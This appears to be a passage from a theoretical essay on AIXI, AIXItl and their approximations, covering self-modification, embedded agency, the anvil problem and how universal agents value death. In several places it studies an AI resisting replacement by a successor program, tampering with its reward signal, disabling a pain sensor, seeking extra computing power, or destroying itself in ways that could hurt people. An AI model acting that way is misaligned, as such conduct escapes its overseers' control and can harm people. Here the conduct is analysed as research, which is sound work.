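An anytime algorithm has no set time by which its answer will be good, so an agent that has to act now cannot know how good its current guess is. Hutter's AIXItl considers only programs with computing time at most t and length at most l. These programs are candidate agents, whereas AIXI's sum covers possible environments. AIXItl runs all the candidates and takes the action of the one that can guarantee the highest expected reward.

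In each cycle, every candidate must print an action and a numerical rating. The rating is meant to be the reward the candidate would earn, on average over the universal mixture, if it chose every action from now on. Unchecked ratings could not be trusted, because a program could print a huge number next to a bad action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore admits only candidates with a proof that their rating never exceeds their actual value in the mixture, whatever the history. The algorithm has a setup phase and a repeating cycle.

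1. Generate every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a limit on the length of proofs, and check whether it encodes a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which such a proof turns up.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. Modify the rest so that a program that takes more than t steps in a cycle is interrupted, with a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action for that cycle.
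4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Find the program with the highest rating and send its action to the environment.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

A computable program can prove something about its value in an uncomputable mixture because its rating only has to be a lower bound. A candidate can search for environment programs for a limited time, add up the weighted rewards it has found, and output the total. Anything it has missed could only raise that total. To preserve this property, Hutter does not rescale the weights to add up to one. With more time, such candidates can get as close as desired to the best achievable value.

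Suppose there are four candidates, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Candidate | Action | Rating | Value in the mixture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | 0.40 | 0.50 | Admitted |
| B | R | 0.60 | 0.70 | Admitted, highest rating |
| C | L | 0.10 | 0.90 | Admitted |
| D | L | 0.95 | 0.30 | Rejected |

AIXItl takes action R. If the logic proves only true statements, it cannot prove that D's rating is valid, because the rating is too high. C would be the best agent of the four, but it cannot give its choice a high rating.

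### The cost and the guarantee

Each cycle takes time proportional to t · 2^l. For l = 100 there are about 10³⁰ possible programs, although 100 bits is only enough for a dozen characters of ordinary text. If each program ran for a billion steps, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need about 30 trillion years to choose one action.

The setup takes even longer. Its running time is proportional to l_P² · 2^(l_P), and l_P is typically much larger than l because a proof about a program has to include the program. With l_P = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ strings to check. The code for AIXItl is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits.

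Hutter's theorem covers every program of at most l bits that needs at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of the required kind within the length limit. It states that AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that of any such program, in every cycle and after every history. Hutter therefore calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than all these programs. The theorem compares only ratings, so one of these programs may still earn more reward than AIXItl, as program C in the example would have.

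Hutter lists several ways a good program can lose out. It may choose excellent actions without being able to justify them in time. Its rating may be valid but have no proof, or only a very long one. It may also have to continue a strategy that another program started. He compares this to chess, where replacing a player is easy between games but hard in the middle of one.

This last problem affects what a rating means. Suppose candidate E starts a long plan with a rating of 0.8, which is correct if E chooses all the later actions. In the next cycle, E runs short of time and can justify a rating of only 0.1. Candidate F has a rating of 0.2 for a different action, so AIXItl follows F and abandons the plan. E's original rating was valid, but it described a future in which E kept choosing the actions. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because the same maximisation chooses all its later actions.

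Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as all three limits grow. Wyeth and Hutter add that a proof of convergence depends on the strength of the proof system. Such a proof also relies on being able to approximate values from below, which can fail when negative rewards are possible.

### Switching programs without changing the rule

AIXItl may take its action from program A in one cycle and from program B in the next, but the routine that selects between them never changes. The switch therefore only looks like an agent replacing its own code. The setup phase fixes the list of candidate programs, and nothing in the environment can alter that list, the rules of proof or the three limits. AIXItl as a whole is one program that computes one policy. Its choice of candidate depends on the history in a fixed way, as Q-learning's estimates do.

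If an observation contains the text of a better program that is one bit too long for the list, AIXItl cannot add it. A candidate already on the list might treat the text as data and imitate the better program, if it could do so within t steps, but this would be learning within a fixed policy. AIXItl uses proofs only to check whether ratings are too high, whereas Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine uses them to decide whether to rewrite its own code.

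### Approximations that run

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They treated learning and planning as separate problems and replaced AIXI's method for each with one that needs less computation.

For learning, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, which efficiently averages over many models in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits. A version of Solomonoff's error bound still applies, so if some model in this smaller class describes the environment well, the mixture soon predicts well too. Without such a model the guarantee doesn't help, and the mixture may not learn to predict an environment with a simple rule that depends on the distant past.

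The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of checking them all. The search builds a tree of histories and keeps an estimate of each one's value. Given enough time, the estimates converge to the true values under the model. During the search, the agent also updates its beliefs about each imagined future, so in principle it explores for the same reason as AIXI. The agent did well on various problems involving chance and hidden information.

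The agent always looks the same number of steps ahead, so it does not discount consistently, and its plans can change simply because time has passed.

AIQI, the agent mentioned earlier that works without an environment model, also drops the look-ahead. In Kim's design, it predicts its return, the discounted sum of its rewards over the next H steps, for each action it could take now. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

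However, returns arrive late. With H = 3, the return for step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, so it is not yet available when the agent chooses an action at step 10. Kim solves this by using several predictors and giving each one only every Nth return, where N is at least H. With N = 3, the predictor used at step 10 learns from the returns for steps 1, 4 and 7, which are all complete by then.

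AIQI avoids the exponential computation of planning because it never constructs a tree of possible futures. But the ideal version still relies on a mixture over an enormous class of predictors, so the first obstacle remains. Kim's experiments used a computable approximation. Kim also proves that AIQI lacks the self-optimising guarantee that Bayes-optimal agents have.

### AIXI as an upper limit

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind whose authors include Hutter and Legg, places AIXI at the top of a scale of machine intelligence, as a limit that real systems can only approach from below. The scale starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Above that is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. As a guide, such a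 group might be tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

The scale is the Legg-Hutter score, and the paper acknowledges that the score's dependence on the universal machine may matter in practice. It also notes that a specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to outperform such an algorithm only as the tests broaden towards all computable tasks, and only if AIXI has been given the same training data.

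The limit also concerns how much an agent can learn from its experience, regardless of computing time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, whose public key is the product of two large primes. A short program can recover the message by searching for the two primes, so AIXI needs very little information to learn how to decrypt it. That program could take an extremely long time to run, but this doesn't affect AIXI's score.

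Computing power is crucial for real systems. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that "effective compute" is growing about tenfold a year. This estimate multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then rounds the result down from 11.25. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Brute-force approximations of AIXI would gain little from this growth in computing power. Each extra bit in l doubles the computation in a cycle of AIXItl, so ten times the computing power allows candidates about 3.3 bits longer. A decade of growth would add 33 bits, or about four characters of text. An exhaustive planner with two actions and two percepts per step would gain about 17 steps of look-ahead in that time.

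The paper agrees that brute-force methods would need very rapidly growing resources to produce steady gains in intelligence. It sees more promise in training large models to predict vast amounts of data, which it interprets as a bounded approximation of universal prediction, and then adding planning. It considers this argument suggestive but incomplete, and notes that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. It adds that even in chess, progress came from searching more efficiently, using heuristics and learned estimates of value. AIXI does not need these shortcuts because its definition puts no limit on computing time.

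## What self-modification means and why AIXI does not need it

An agent might rewrite its code to think faster or to behave better. AIXI would gain nothing from thinking faster, because its definition puts no limit on computing time, and its behaviour is already the best possible by its own standard. These two points make up most of the argument that AIXI has no use for self-modification. But the term "self-modification" covers several different changes, and the argument is different for each.

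### Five kinds of change

A chess computer can illustrate them.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Learning under a fixed policy | It beats an opponent it used to lose to, because its rule for choosing moves takes past games into account |
| A faster program for the same policy | New code finds the same moves in half the time |
| A new policy | New code chooses different moves after the same games |
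| New goals or beliefs | It starts to value a draw as highly as a win, or to assume that opponents never sacrifice a queen |
| Change from outside | An engineer replaces its code overnight |

Everitt and colleagues classify Q-learning as learning rather than policy modification. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) instead sorts self-modification by its target, which may be a system's working rules, the mechanisms that revise those rules, or the criteria for judging revisions. Koch counts a learned quantity, such as a network's weight, as a low-level rule, so a system that contains its own update mechanism may modify itself just by learning. Q-learning would presumably qualify. The two accounts agree on what happens inside the machine but differ on whether "the rule" means the current table of estimates or the complete mapping that generates it.

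Under the complete-mapping standard, AIXI learns but does not modify itself. This is especially clear because its formula stores no estimates. AIXI can receive even a whole algorithm as an observation, whereas installing that algorithm on a robot would change the robot's code. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that a designer could put special-purpose algorithms into the first percept, though Hutter admits it would then be cheating to say that the agent had none built in.

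Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, define adaptability as finding better actions for the same situation, and self-improvement as finding the same action sooner. They point out that self-improvement in this sense makes no difference in Hutter's framework, because the agent and its environment each wait while the other computes. The agent cannot tell whether its latest percept took a second or a billion years to produce. More fundamentally, no program computes AIXI's policy, so AIXI has no code to speed up. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

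A new policy would replace the maximisation, and an agent that switched to a policy with a lower value would no longer be AIXI. New goals would replace the sum of rewards with some other function of the history. New beliefs would mean different prior weights, such as those of another universal machine. Dropping a refuted environment does not count, because that is ordinary learning. In Hutter's model, no action can change any of these parts of the formula.

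Everitt and colleagues observe that any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action matches that policy. Anyone who can set an agent's goals can therefore produce any behaviour without changing the policy directly.

AIXI might still interfere with its rewards. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests that it would probably resist hacking into its own reward feedback, because doing so is unlikely to help its long-term survival. Everitt and colleagues classify such interference as wireheading and distinguish it from self-modification. The agent corrupts the signal it receives but keeps its goal of maximising that signal.

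Whether a change comes from outside a system depends on where one draws the system's boundary. When developers train a neural network, a separate program adjusts the network's weights. Koch calls this modification but not self-modification. If the boundary also includes the training program, the combined system may be modifying itself. Koch insists that widening the boundary only changes the object under discussion and does not show that the network alone can do more than before. In Hutter's model, the private work tapes fix the boundary and rule out any change from outside.

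Koch also distinguishes reflexive changes from blind ones. A change is reflexive if the system's representation of what it is changing helps cause the change, as when the robot plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code. The Mars rover that wrecks its computer by hitting a rock makes a blind change, although its own action caused the damage.

### The argument in four premises

The case that AIXI has nothing to gain from rewriting itself rests on four premises:

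1. A rewritten agent still follows some policy.
2. AIXI's policy already has the highest value in the universal mixture, after every history.
3. Computation costs the agent nothing.
4. Only the agent's actions affect the environment, and its code does not.

It follows that no rewrite raises AIXI's expected reward.

Suppose an agent runs one program for 99 steps and then replaces it with another. A single rule describes all of its behaviour: give the old program's action up to step 99, and the new program's action from step 100. If the agent rewrites itself only after certain experiences, the rule can include that condition too. Call this combined rule π′. It is one of the policies over which AIXI maximises, so

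V(π′, ξ) ≤ V(AIXI, ξ)

The same inequality holds from any later history. Premises 1 and 2 therefore rule out any gain from a rewrite that changes the agent's behaviour. A rewrite that leaves behaviour unchanged might still benefit the agent if the new code ran faster or used less power, or if somebody rewarded the agent for having it. Premises 3 and 4 exclude these benefits.

In the earlier example with actions L and R, AIXI tries R with five steps left and learns from the reward of 0 that it is in environment A. It could now install a program that always takes L, which would earn 2.0 over the remaining four steps. But AIXI's existing policy also takes L four times, so installing the program would gain it nothing. An agent whose program always takes R would earn 0 over the same four steps, so it would gain 2.0 by installing the new program. Under the four premises, rewriting benefits only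 an agent whose current policy is not optimal.

The argument does not give AIXI a reason to refuse a rewrite that keeps its value the same, because the definition leaves ties open.

The argument does not depend on AIXI being general. An agent that can do nothing except play noughts and crosses also has no use for self-modification if it satisfies the four premises. It does so if it plays perfectly against an opponent whose habits it knows, its computation takes no time or resources, and nothing outside it can see or change its code.

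### Best by whose prior?

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, since even a wrecked machine follows a policy of doing nothing. It assumes that we can tell which events are the agent's actions, and Hutter's model guarantees this.

Premise 2 is a theorem about expected reward under a particular prior. This can be far from actual reward, as the dogmatic priors described earlier show. In the bit-prediction example, an engineer who knew the task could raise AIXI's score by replacing its policy, yet AIXI would calculate that the replacement loses reward. The argument is correct that no rewrite improves AIXI's expected reward by AIXI's own calculation, but a rewrite could still make its predictions more accurate for someone relying on them.

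Leike and Hutter show that the problem extends beyond one contrived task. Without further assumptions about the universal machine, they cannot guarantee that AIXI succeeds in every sequence prediction task, or even every bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

A prior can be a poor fit even if no one designed it to be. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth will do better here than universal AI. For example, few people would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by an agent that still had to learn what a road is, although Google's driving system would do worse than universal AI at anything unrelated to driving.

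Training removes some of this disadvantage. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states that if AIXI receives background knowledge in its first percept, the bound on its prediction errors depends only on how much information about the environment is missing from that knowledge. A driving manual could help it avoid many crashes without changing its policy. But the bound covers only prediction, and more reading would not overcome a dogmatic prior.

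### When thinking takes time

Premise 3 was a deliberate choice. Hutter counts separating data efficiency from computing time among the key insights behind the theory. Unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, he notes, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define well. Setting computation aside let him concentrate on defining the problem. The drawback is that AIXI generally needs unlimited computing resources for every new input, as Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in his paper *Goedel Machines*.

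No real machine meets this condition. Zimmermann and colleagues replace Hutter's loop with one in which agent and environment move at the same time. Both are Moore machines, which have a finite number of internal states and read one symbol and output one symbol on every clock tick. If the agent needs many ticks for a calculation, the environment keeps reacting to whatever the agent outputs in the meantime.

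Suppose such an environment sets a new puzzle every ten ticks and gives a reward of 1 for each tick on which the agent's output is the right answer. A program that takes six ticks to solve a puzzle earns 4 per puzzle, and a program that takes one tick earns 9. If installing the faster program takes fifty ticks, during which the agent earns nothing, the agent gives up 20 units of reward and recovers them over the next four puzzles. After that, it gains 5 units per puzzle from the rewrite. In Hutter's loop the two programs would earn the same, because the environment would wait for the agent's output.

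Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 500 randomly generated environments. For each number of internal states, they drew 100,000 random Moore machines as agents and let each one act for 100 steps in every environment. They measured an agent's loss as the gap between its score and the best score that any agent in the group achieved in that environment, then looked for the agent whose largest loss was smallest. That smallest value fell as agents were given more states, though each added state helped less. They call the result preliminary. The simulation shows that having more states helps, but none of the agents rewrote itself, so it doesn't show whether an agent could benefit from enlarging itself.

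Speed can matter even if the environment waits for the agent to act. In AIXItl, a faster version of a candidate program may finish within the time limit and win a vote that the slower version would lose. This can change the agent's action, so making a program faster can amount to changing the policy. Similarly, a chess engine that runs twice as fast will search further in its allotted time and sometimes choose a different move.

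Faster hardware helps an agent when it makes the agent faster relative to its surroundings. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and asks whether the inhabitants of a simulated world could notice if everything in it sped up uniformly. An agent in such a world would gain nothing from faster hardware, because its problems would speed up too.

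### When the code is visible

Premise 4 fails wherever something outside the agent can read its code. Programs A and B, the two bit-counting programs from the start, always send the same actions, but A stores every observation and B stores a single bit. Suppose an inspector gives a reward of 10 to any machine that stores only one bit. Only B gets the reward. Value now depends on the program p as well as the policy, so it must be written V(p, ν) instead of V(π, ν). Finding the best policy no longer determines which program to run, and an agent running A would gain by switching to B.

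The inspector example is artificial, but people do ask to see how a system works before they trust it. In a game set in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots, a trading partner checks the player's code before handing over its goods. A machine can also reveal something about its computations without showing its code, for example through the heat it gives off.

Physical agents also break the premise in more ordinary ways. Hutter notes that a malfunctioning robot earns less reward, so a robot that maximises reward will try to maintain itself. But it may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, which leaves too little time to learn that batteries need charging. Hutter concludes that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive. An empty battery stops the robot from carrying out its policy, which cannot happen to a machine with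 a private tape and unlimited computation.

Other models drop the premise from the start. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) lets the environment read and write the agent's code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines intelligence for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits it in time and space, so premises 3 and 4 both fail.

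### General intelligence without rewriting

The Legg-Hutter score is a function of an agent's policy, so two agents that behave identically get the same score, even if one has rewritten itself a thousand times and the other has always run the same program. AIXI gets the highest possible score without ever modifying itself. In this theory, then, self-modification is not part of general intelligence but at most a way for some machines to increase it.

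AIXI's example has no bearing on whether a bounded machine needs self-modification, a question that *From AGI to ASI* treats as open. The paper distinguishes three ways in which AI systems could keep improving AI. They could write better code and designs, including chip designs; produce data, tools and proofs that save later systems from repeating work; or divide work among specialised agents and reinvest the resources this frees. Only the first resembles an agent rewriting its own program. The paper's example of improvement through data with a fixed design is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games.

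The paper also gives reasons for doubt. Improvement may stall if systems cannot evaluate their changes well enough, or if the resources needed for each further gain grow rapidly. Even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to build chips.

Evaluation is also the difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which imagines an agent called Emmy who is part of her own environment. Emmy can improve herself, but she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about the world, so she cannot use a universal mixture to compare policies. She must judge whether a proposed change would help and whether it would alter her goals in ways she does not want. Because her current policy may be far from the best, she has more to gain from a rewrite than AIXI does, and a greater chance of making herself worse.

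## Whether AIXI can foresee changes to its own machinery

AIXI gains nothing from rewriting its own program as long as it affects the world only through its actions. But if a robot ran something like AIXI, a falling object could destroy its computer or a download could replace its program. To act sensibly, the robot would have to foresee these changes.

### The anvil problem

Suppose an anvil hangs over the robot's computer, and the robot can pull the rope that holds it up. Critics of AIXI suspect the robot would sooner or later pull the rope just to find out what happens. They call this the anvil problem.

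Their suspicion comes from AIXI's assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step. The formula doesn't make those later choices depend on a working computer.

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step and has 1,000 steps left. Pulling the rope takes one step, which earns nothing. AIXI gives 1% of its weight to the hypothesis that the rope opens a door to a room where every step earns 1. The expected gain from the room is about 5, and pulling forgoes 0.5, so pulling looks better by about 4.5. In fact the anvil falls, and the robot loses the 500 it would have earned.

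AIXI would leave the rope alone if it gave more than about 0.9% of its weight to the hypothesis that pulling it ends all reward. Its choice therefore depends on whether it can hold such a hypothesis and how much weight the hypothesis would get.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* contrasts Emmy, who is part of her own world, with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can hold every possible game in his head. He may not know which one he is playing, but he knows how each game would respond to the buttons he presses. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game.

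AIXI is the formal model of an agent like Alexei, and *Embedded Agency* calls both of them dualistic. Emmy differs from them in four connected ways. She has no clearly defined input or output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so an anvil can damage her just as it can damage a table.

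AIXI's dualistic set-up, which treats the agent as separate from its environment, makes it easy to define what would happen if the agent acted differently. This becomes surprisingly hard once the agent's choice is just another fact about the world. In the paper's example, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If the agent can work out from its own code that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, so its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

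An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. One such agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. It would then not take the $10, so P would be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "a proof of P would make P true" can also prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

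In AIXI, every action has a defined result, including the actions AIXI will not take, because each of its environment programs accepts any sequence of actions. If the model also included the agent's own computer, some of those results might no longer be defined.

### A trade in Botworld

A dualistic agent can overlook a rewrite that would benefit it, as well as damage like that from the anvil. The clearest example is the Botworld trading game mentioned earlier. Botworld's robots carry items and run programs on small computers that other robots can inspect. *Exploring Botworld* lists this precommitment game alongside versions of familiar game theory problems, such as a stag hunt in which two robots must attack a shielded robot at the same moment to win its items.

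The precommitment game has two cells and lasts five steps. The player's robot, Rob, starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1. The other robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100, and its shields are too strong for Rob to destroy it in time. The player's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell hold after the fifth step.

Omega will drop its cargo on the third step if it is sure that Rob will drop his on the same step. It cannot simulate Rob's computer, which may be enormous, so it checks the first eight registers, the numbered slots of memory that hold Rob's program, input, output and other data. Those registers must contain the command to drop the cargo, a loop that waits for the next step, a short program that issues the command, and another waiting loop. After that loop, Rob may run any code he likes. This test prevents anyone from cheating Omega,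 though it may also lead Omega to turn away honest traders.

| Step | A robot built to win | A robot running AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves right | Moves right |
| 2 | Puts the required code in its registers | Does nothing, with AIXItl still in its registers |
| 3 | Drops $1 while Omega drops $100 | Drops $1 while Omega keeps its $100 |
| 4 | Lifts the $100 | Finds no $100 to lift |
| 5 | Returns home with $100 | Returns home with $1 at most |

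AIXItl fails at step 2 because it chooses only what goes into the output register. It can send the command to drop the cargo but cannot replace the program that sends it. It can match the winning robot's outward behaviour on the first three steps and still fail Omega's test, because Omega looks at the code. Even if the game repeats endlessly and Rob's memory survives between rounds, AIXItl can only learn that Omega never trades with it. Exact AIXI would do no better if Botworld allowed an uncomputable program.

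Hutter's theorem about AIXItl still holds, because it compares programs by their value in a mixture of environments that receive only actions, whereas Omega also receives the code. The game refutes the stronger idea that AIXItl, once installed in a world, would remain at least as good as every program of its size and speed. The winning robot is a fixed script written by a programmer who knew the rules, and it would be useless in any other game.

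A related game avoids the possible objection that this one is unfair because few trading partners read each other's memory. In the related game, Omega only monitors the temperature of Rob's computer. Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but working out how to exploit it takes a great deal of computation, which heats the computer. Omega defects whenever the computer heats up. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, each gets 1.

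A sensible robot would stay cool and get 2. AIXItl runs vast numbers of candidate programs in every cycle, whatever it has learned, so it always runs hot and gets 1. Rob might try to stay hot all the time and still cooperate, so that Omega could learn nothing from his temperature. That could work on an Omega that learns from experience, but not on one that has committed to defecting against any hot machine.

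### Changing what counts as an action

A defender of AIXItl can blame the wiring. The definition leaves the sets of actions and percepts open, so nothing forces an engineer to connect AIXItl to the output register alone. An action could instead be the text of a whole program for Rob's computer:

1. Send the current state of the computer to AIXItl as a percept.
2. Read AIXItl's action, which is a new program.
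3. Save a backup of AIXItl.
4. Run the new program until it ends, then restore the backup.

The engineer would also have to choose a programming language in which every program halts and no program can access the backup. With this wiring, Rob could win the trade. Omega checks only eight registers, so the backup could sit in a ninth, and the code that runs after the last waiting loop could restore it.

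This is a good answer to the claim that a machine running AIXItl can never change its own code. But it only moves the boundary between agent and world. AIXItl still cannot control the backup or the routine that restores it, and has no reason to think its existence depends on them. An Omega that required every other register to be empty would again refuse to trade.

Connecting AIXItl's output directly to its own program register would remove the protected backup, and most of what theorists can prove about AIXItl would no longer apply. The machine would run AIXItl for one step and then whatever program it had written, which might not model its environment or even execute. AIXItl would start with no more knowledge of its code than a beginner who edits a program at random, which usually breaks it.

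### Environments that stop listening

The strongest defence of AIXI is based on its hypotheses rather than its wiring. AIXI considers every computable environment, including ones that respond to its actions until an anvil falls and ignore them from then on.

AIXI's formula handles such an environment correctly. It still maximises over actions after the anvil falls, but every action then leads to the same percepts and so has the same value. If the reward is 0 at every later step, that value is 0. The hypothesis that this act ends its influence is enough for AIXI, which doesn't have to believe that the computer under the anvil produces its choices.

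The environment may also replace the agent with a successor. Suppose that in the two-action example, AIXI knows it is in environment A, where L earns 0.5 and R earns nothing, and that ten steps remain. At a terminal, it can spend one step installing a program that always takes R, for a reward of 1. The installation is harmless under one hypothesis, but under the other, the new program controls the robot from then on.

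| Choice | If the installation is harmless | If the new program takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Install it | 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 | 1 |
| Refuse and take L | 5 | 5 |

AIXI refuses if it assigns more than about 11% of its weight to the takeover hypothesis. It can therefore treat a rewrite of the robot like any other event that has consequences. The successor in such a hypothesis must be computable, so it cannot be AIXI itself, which is incomputable and lies outside its own hypothesis class. This restriction hardly matters when the successor is a damaged robot or one running a crude new program.

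This reply shows that AIXI can represent the loss of its own influence, but not that it would take the possibility seriously in time. Suppose the program for "pulling the rope ends my influence" is 20 bits longer than the program for "pulling the rope does nothing much". Its prior weight is then smaller by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Both programs predict the same percepts until someone pulls the rope, so no number of observations before then changes the ratio.

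At those odds, the danger subtracts about 0.0005 from the value of pulling the rope and the hoped-for room adds 5, so AIXI pulls it. If the hypothesis were right, its weight would rise sharply just after the anvil fell, when AIXI could no longer use it.

The 20-bit figure is an assumption, and it is probably too high for some kinds of damage. An agent that has watched anvils crush tables and cameras has evidence for a short program that contains the laws of mechanics. An exception for the robot's own arms would take extra code, so the simplest hypothesis already predicts that an anvil would disable them.

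Damage to the computer is harder for AIXI to foresee. The environment program has to insert the agent's action somewhere in the simulated world, perhaps as a voltage on the wires that leave the computer. If the voltage arrives there regardless of what happens to the processor, the simulated agent keeps acting even after its processor is crushed. AIXI might then guard its cables and motors but take little care of its processor.

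### Learning from harmless interference

Evidence about the rope has to come from other events that the agent survives and that the two hypotheses predict differently. Engineers could unplug the robot's motors for a few steps, or cut the power to part of its computer. Suppose that the danger hypothesis belongs to a broader theory that the agent's outputs have no effect once something disturbs its hardware. If this theory predicts with certainty that the arm will not move, and the rival hypothesis gives this an even chance, then seeing the arm stay still doubles the odds in favour of danger.

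Fourteen such observations would raise the odds from one in a million to one in 64, which is above the 0.9% at which AIXI leaves the rope alone. More surprising results would raise the odds faster. If each observed result had only one chance in a thousand under the rival, two tests would bring the odds to about even.

None of these tests involves an anvil, so a third hypothesis, that unplugging matters and anvils do not, would fit them just as well. To discount it, AIXI must rely on its preference for short programs, which gives less weight to a theory with a special exception for anvils.

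Interference with the processor is harder to handle, because it changes which action the agent sends. Suppose AIXI's calculation favours L, but an electrode on the processor makes the robot send R. If the history records R, AIXI will carry on as if one wrong action had been sent and it would control every action from then on. The history contains no sign of the electrode, because R had its usual consequences.

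The definition can be changed to deal with this problem. Before each step, the modified agent ignores the recorded actions and works out from its percepts what AIXI would have done at every earlier step. It then finds that it chose L while its camera showed the arm doing R. If this happens only when the electrode is on, the agent learns that the electrode affects what the arm does.

Let f be the rule by which the interference turns a chosen action into the one the robot performs. Let μ be the true environment, and let μ_f be an environment that applies f to each action and then responds as μ would. The modified agent in μ receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI in μ_f. If f and μ are computable, μ_f is one of AIXI's hypotheses, so the agent can learn about damage to its processor as it would any other fact about the environment.

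The argument that an agent could learn about the danger of anvils from experiments with electrodes is still informal. It assumes that the engineers interfere harmlessly with the processor before they give the robot anything dangerous to operate, and that the agent's simplest explanation of the results extends to a crushed processor. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a carefully supervised machine, but they are much less safe for one that has to teach itself everything, since a single early mistake can be irreversible.

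Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop an anvil on itself. He argues that people believed for centuries in souls separate from their bodies and mostly came to no harm. The comparison leaves out pain, which makes small injuries unpleasant even for people who don't know what a brain does. People who cannot feel pain often seriously harm themselves by walking on injured feet or jumping from heights.

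Engineers could give a robot something similar to pain by lowering its reward whenever a sensor detects pressure or heat near its computer. AIXI would learn to avoid low reward without knowing what the sensor was protecting. But a pain signal covers only the dangers its designer thought of, and the agent might find it easier to disable the sensor than to avoid the heat. A designer could also give the agent the goal of preserving its own code, as Ring and Orseau do with their survival agent.

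Damage is also easier to foresee than improvement. An agent can foresee the result of an anvil falling on its hardware just by predicting that its outputs will stop having any effect. Predicting what it would do with ten times the computing power is harder, because it generally cannot work out in advance what a better version of itself would choose. This problem arises only for approximations of AIXI, since exact AIXI has no better version.

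An approximation also makes mistakes, and the modified agent might take its own past mistakes for interference. It could start to seek more computing power because it concludes that this prevents interference. Nobody has proved whether this would happen.

### Death as missing probability

So far, the agent has gone on receiving percepts after the anvil falls, even if they are blank and worth nothing. Some critics have claimed that an agent with fixed input and output channels can't represent the end of its percepts. AIXI can, because its mixture includes semimeasures. In an environment ν, after history h and action a, the missing probability is

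L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

The probabilities that AIXI's model assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* defines the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies on that step. If no percept arrives, the agent cannot act again, because a policy only gives actions for histories that end in a percept. The paper proves that, for any policy, dying has the same value as entering a permanent state in which every reward is 0. AIXI therefore assigns a value to its death, although its definition does not explicitly include one.

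Valuing death at zero has the odd effect that subtracting the same amount from every reward can change whether an agent chooses to live. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either die now or live for ten more steps with a reward of 0.3 on each. Living is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −7 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

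In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, because every option loses the same amount. Here it can change them, because a dead agent receives no rewards and the value of death therefore stays the same. The paper proves the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that means certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

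A designer who wants to avoid this can add an explicit death state to the environment and subtract 1 from the reward there too. The agent then loses 10 over the ten steps if it dies and 7 if it lives, so it prefers to live.

The paper also considers using the effect as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards might destroy itself as soon as it could, before improving itself into a superintelligence. Unlike most proposed tripwires, this one would not need anybody to specify and enforce a condition that the agent must not violate. But the agent would try to destroy itself by any means it could find, and some of those could hurt people. The paper accepts that a suicidal agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

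### Why survival breeds confidence

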